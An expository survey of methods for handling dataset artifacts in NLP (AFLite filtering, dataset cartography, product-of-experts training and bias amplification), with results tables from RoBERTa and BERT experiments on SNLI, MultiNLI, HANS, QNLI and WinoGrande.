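To test whether filtering SNLI improves accuracy on other data, the researchers trained RoBERTa on all of SNLI, on the third that AFLite kept, and on a random third. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs. The HANS rows cover only pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

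| Test data | All 550,000 pairs | Random 182,000 | AFLite's 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, premise's words in any order | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, an unbroken stretch of the premise | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, a complete phrase of the premise | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| Stress tests on antonyms and numbers | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| Diagnostic pairs on world knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |

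Training on AFLite's selection gave much higher scores on HANS than training on a random third of the data, though the random third did better on world knowledge. The HANS scores would also rise if filtering had merely made the model less likely to answer "entailment". Results on the entailment pairs would show whether this happened, but the comparison doesn't include them.

A stricter run of the filter kept 92,000 training pairs and filtered the evaluation pairs too. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original data to 62.6% on the filtered data. The smaller training set explains little of this, because training on a random 92,000 pairs still gave 88.3% on ordinary SNLI. But people's accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filtered pairs are harder for reasons besides the loss of artifacts. Some of RoBERTa's drop also came from using its own vectors to choose the pairs. When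 the filter used an older network's vectors instead, RoBERTa scored 78.9%, though that filter kept more pairs.

For reading comprehension, the closest test is on QNLI, which turns SQuAD into question-sentence pairs and asks whether the sentence contains the answer. Filtering with AFLite lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 93.7% to 77.7%. The accuracy of a RoBERTa model given only the sentence fell less, from 63.9% to 59.4%, so most of what AFLite removed was not a cue in the sentence alone.

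### Dataset cartography

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, choose examples by how a model's predictions change while it trains. After each of E passes through the data, they record the probability pₑ that the model gives the correct label of an example. Two numbers summarise this record:

confidence: μ = (1/E) × Σ pₑ

variability: σ = √((1/E) × Σ (pₑ − μ)²)

Here are three invented examples over five passes:

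| Probability of the correct label | μ | σ | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.07 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.27 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Hard to learn |

"Ambiguous" here describes an example on which the model's predictions keep changing during training, though a person may find it clear. Most examples in the datasets studied were easy to learn, as one would expect if a few simple patterns are enough to classify most of the data.

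The researchers then trained new RoBERTa models on only a third of each dataset. They measured in-distribution performance on SNLI, QNLI and WinoGrande, where the task is to decide which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. They also tested the SNLI models on diagnostic NLI pairs, the QNLI models on SQuAD with Jia and Liang's distractor sentences, and the WinoGrande models on WSC, an older set of similar problems.

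| Training data | SNLI | Diagnostic pairs | QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD | WinoGrande | WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0 | 61.8 | 93.7 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 91.3 | 60.4 | 92.7 | 78.3 | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Most confident third | – | – | – | – | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| AFLite's third | – | – | – | – | 76.8 | 86.6 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 91.8 | 62.0 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Ambiguous third | 92.2 | 63.5 | 93.8 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 87.6 |

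Training on the ambiguous third of the data beat training on a random third on every test. It also beat training on the full dataset on all three out-of-distribution tests, but only by about two points. On adversarial SQuAD, the gain over a random third is 5.6 points, which is good evidence that the choice of examples matters. However, QNLI's format has the model judge one sentence at a time, so it never has to choose between the distractor and the right answer, as it would in extractive question answering.

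Some easy examples are still necessary. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, or on smaller ambiguous subsets, it stayed at chance. Random subsets of the same size worked until they shrank to 1%. Training succeeded when a tenth of the ambiguous 17% was replaced with easy examples. The method also doesn't save computing the first time, because finding the ambiguous examples requires training a model on the whole dataset.

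Gardner and colleagues tested whether the ambiguous part of SNLI has fewer artifacts, using their z-test, which flags words that occur too often with one label. They balanced the labels in that part and compared it with a random sample of the same size, about 24% of the data. Far fewer words in the ambiguous part were significantly associated with a label, and both weak and strong associations shrank, even though the examples were selected without regard to individual words. This result fits the idea that artifacts make examples easy, but it doesn't prove that having fewer artifacts caused the better scores on other data.

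### Examples with wrong labels

A model also gives the stored label a low probability if that label is wrong. In one hard-to-learn WinoGrande example, Amy's handwriting was meticulous and Cynthia's was sloppy, and the task is to identify which of them was careless. The stored answer is Amy, but it should be Cynthia. A counterexample to a shortcut can produce the same record of low probabilities even though its label is right.

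To measure how many hard examples are mislabelled, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples, choosing ones that had been easy to learn. After they retrained RoBERTa, its confidence alone was enough to separate the flipped examples from the clean ones. They then used the same method on the original labels and flagged 31 of WinoGrande's 40,000 examples and about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged SNLI pairs without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged pairs to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones.

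Deleting every flagged pair would therefore remove many errors, but about a quarter of the deleted pairs, or some 3,600 in SNLI, would be sound examples that are hard for the model. Losing them could matter, because Tu and colleagues traced most of the progress on HANS to a few hundred hard examples in MultiNLI.

AFLite has the opposite problem. It tends to keep mislabeled examples, because a linear classifier rarely predicts their incorrect labels. If all 15,000 flagged SNLI pairs survived the strict filter, their share would rise from 3% of the data to 16%. This is an upper limit, but a higher share of wrong labels may help explain why people did ten points worse on the pairs the filter kept.

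### Product-of-experts training

Instead of deleting anything, two groups changed the loss in 2019. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, both start by training a biased model on features that they suspect, such as word overlap. They freeze it and train the main model together with it. If b(k) is the biased model's probability for label k and p(k) is the main model's, the combined probability is

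p̂(k) = p(k)b(k) / Σⱼ p(j)b(j)

and the loss for an example with correct label y is −log p̂(y). Each model acts as an "expert", and the method multiplies their opinions. Only the main model answers the test questions.

Take 100 NLI pairs with high word overlap, of which 90 are entailments and 10 are not. The biased model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 for all of them. At the start, the main model gives both labels 0.5, so the combined probability of "entailment" is also 0.9. Training pushes the main model's score for the correct label up by an amount proportional to 1 minus the probability of that label:

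| | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each entailment | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Loss on each non-entailment | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Push towards "entailment" from 90 pairs | 90 × 0.5 = 45 | 90 × 0.1 = 9 |
| Push away from it from 10 pairs | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 |
| Net push | 40 | 0 |

In ordinary training, the model quickly learns to answer "entailment" when it sees overlap. With the product of experts, the two pushes cancel, so overlap doesn't help the main model and it has to rely on other evidence. They cancel exactly for any number of labels, as long as the biased model's probabilities match the data. By contrast, the simple weights in the first table left contradictions ahead by 16 to 9.

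Clark and colleagues saw this weakness of weighting in an experiment with an artificial cue. They prefixed each MultiNLI hypothesis with a token that usually ruled out one of the three labels. The biased model then gave the correct label a probability near 0.5 for almost every example, so all the weights were about the same. On test data with the cue randomised, ordinary training scored 68.1%, weighting 70.4% and the product of experts 77.3%. Training without a useful cue scored 78.9%.

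The product has its own weakness. It assumes that, for a given label, the suspect features tell nothing about the rest of the input. When the researchers broke this assumption by adding a second token that revealed whether the first could be trusted, the main model learned to subtract the biased model's opinion. It gave the label that the cue pointed to only 22.5%, although an unbiased model would give it 33%. They therefore let the main model learn how far to trust the biased one on each input:

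p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

When g(x) = 0, the biased model has no effect. Training often pushed g(x) close to 0 for every example, which amounts to ordinary training, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage this.

### Results on reading comprehension and HANS

For SQuAD, Clark and colleagues used a biased model that scores each sentence by the words it shares with the question. For TriviaQA, they removed all questions about places from the training data and tested on questions about places. The biased model for TriviaQA used only whether a word names a person, a place or something else. The main model was a version of BiDAF. The table gives F1 for SQuAD and exact match for TriviaQA.

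| Training | SQuAD with distractors | Ordinary SQuAD | TriviaQA, places | Ordinary TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.5 | 80.6 | 41.2 | 59.3 |
| Weighting | 41.6 | 80.6 | 40.1 | 59.2 |
| Product of experts | 47.2 | 78.6 | 44.4 | 60.0 |
| Learned trust with penalty | 51.8 | 75.9 | 47.8 | 57.7 |

Weighting had no effect here. The product of experts gained three to five points on the difficult questions and lost two on ordinary SQuAD. The learned version's nine-point gain is inflated because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the test set, as they acknowledge. They also ignored pronouns and numbers when counting shared words, knowing that the distractors never share these with the question. With a plain word count, the product of experts scored 44.4% with distractors, less than two points above ordinary training.

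He et al. trained BERT on MultiNLI with a biased model that uses word overlap, negation and length. As a crude alternative, they also tried deleting every example that the biased model gets right. The HANS scores below are F1 for each answer, averaged over the three kinds of overlap.

| Training | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 67.3 | 6.7 |
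| Product of experts | 81.7 | 74.8 | 57.7 |
| Deletion | 51.7 | 7.9 | 66.5 |

On HANS, a model that always gives the same answer gets an F1 of about 67 for that answer and 0 for the other. Ordinary BERT was therefore answering "entailment" almost every time. BERT trained on the data left after deletion almost always answered "non-entailment", as we would expect from the "not" example. Only the product of experts improved both F1 scores.

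The size of the gain is uncertain. The 2022 talk by He gives the starting score for non-entailments as 36.4, but the paper's three scores are 7.8, 0.4 and 11.9, which average 6.7. BERT also made only four passes through the data in ordinary training, compared with eight with the product of experts. Tu and colleagues later found that ordinary BERT keeps improving on HANS until about the tenth pass, and according to the talk, training pretrained models for longer can beat such methods. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose only from 62.4% to 67.9% with the product of experts, and to 69.2% with simple weighting, with large differences between runs.

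The benefit also depends on guessing the right artifact. With a biased model that was given only the hypothesis, BERT's score on non-entailments reached 48.1, about ten points lower than with the overlap features. The features that worked best on HANS hardly helped on a test that adds an irrelevant negation to each hypothesis, where the F1 score for entailment rose from 2.4 to 4.3.

Down-weighting works only if the artifact fails to predict the label in some training examples. He et al. showed this by adding a label to the front of each SNLI hypothesis. When the added label was correct in 90% of the training pairs and random in the rest, ordinary models lost about 20 points on test pairs with random added labels, while the product of experts lost at most about 5. When the added label was always correct in training, every model ended up guessing. The product of experts failed because its biased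 model already predicted every training label, which left the main model nothing to learn.

The method is still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, from 2026, applies it to SNLI.

### The limits of balancing

Filtering and balancing remove whole examples because of a single feature. Gardner and colleagues point out that this could make a word disappear from the training data. Almost every SNLI hypothesis with "nobody" is a contradiction, so a filter that removes the predictable ones leaves few or none. The model then has little or no chance to learn from legitimate uses of "nobody", which does contradict many premises.

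Balancing can fail even if plenty of examples remain. One experiment trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI pairs with high word overlap and equal numbers of each label, so overlap didn't predict the label. The model's accuracy still changed on pairs with little overlap, because they require different knowledge, such as which words are synonyms, and the training set had few examples of it. Balancing film titles in reviews doesn't have this problem, because the words that express an opinion are the same whichever film is reviewed.

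Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that filtering can ever fully solve the problem of artifacts. A stronger filter finds subtler patterns, and a filter as capable as the model under test would leave only examples from which that model can learn nothing. They describe an arms race in which designers filter a dataset and larger models solve it within a year or two. The best F1 on DROP, whose writers had to fool BiDAF, rose from 47% to 88%, and the best score on ReCoRD, another filtered reading dataset, rose from 47% to 94%. They take these gains as a sign that the models found new spurious associations. The models may also have become better readers, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

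Their other objection, that readers need default meanings, applies to facts as well as words. The answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" depends on the year and on whether the question is about the real world or a television series. A perfectly balanced dataset would leave a model without a default answer. Elsewhere in the paper they recommend that a model without enough context should abstain or ask, which fits awkwardly with this argument. They accept that balancing removes some spurious associations and can improve generalisation, but they argue against treating it as a complete solution.

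A model that answers from a prompt has no training loss to adjust, but the examples in the prompt can still be unbalanced. He reports experiments in which a cue such as punctuation perfectly predicted the label in GPT-3's prompts. The model did much better on questions where the cue matched the correct label than on those where it didn't. The gap was smaller when the cue was rarer and less reliable, when the prompt had 32 examples instead of 8, and when the labels were words such as "Positive" instead of digits.

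### Training on more bias

If filtering always leaves some artifacts behind, a good score after training on filtered data is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned not to rely on artifacts or may just have been trained on fewer of them. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, therefore propose strengthening the artifacts in the training set when evaluating models. They remove the training examples that contradict the artifacts and test only on examples that do contradict them. They don't recommend collecting biased data or training useful systems this way.

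They find the contradicting examples in one of three ways, always with a small RoBERTa model:

- the examples that are hardest to learn, according to dataset cartography
- the examples that are hardest to learn for a model that sees only part of the input, such as the hypothesis
- *minority examples*, found by grouping examples that the model represents similarly and taking those whose label differs from the most common one in their group

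On MultiNLI this leaves 79% of the training data. The selected test examples are difficult even for a large model trained on all of MultiNLI, which scored 90.4% on the ordinary test set but 79.7% on the examples that a model given partial input gets wrong, 71.9% on the minority examples and 59.9% on the hardest to learn. Wrong labels probably lower the last score, because they are concentrated among the hardest-to-learn examples.

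Removing the contradicting examples from training lowered accuracy further. The average additional drop across four datasets and two large models was 10.1 points for the hardest examples, 15.8 for partial input and 31.8 for minority examples. Two of the datasets, ANLI and WANLI, had been designed to contain fewer artifacts.

Reif and Schwartz then put some of the contradicting examples back. A small number helped a lot, but further gains required many more. Standard methods for reducing bias brought little or no improvement on the amplified training sets. This is unsurprising for down-weighting, which works by giving counterexamples more influence, because Reif and Schwartz had removed the ones they could find. Removing them also makes the test very severe. If nearly every training example fits both the shortcut and the intended rule, the data don't favour either, and the result depends mostly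 on what the model learned in pretraining and on which rule is easier to learn.
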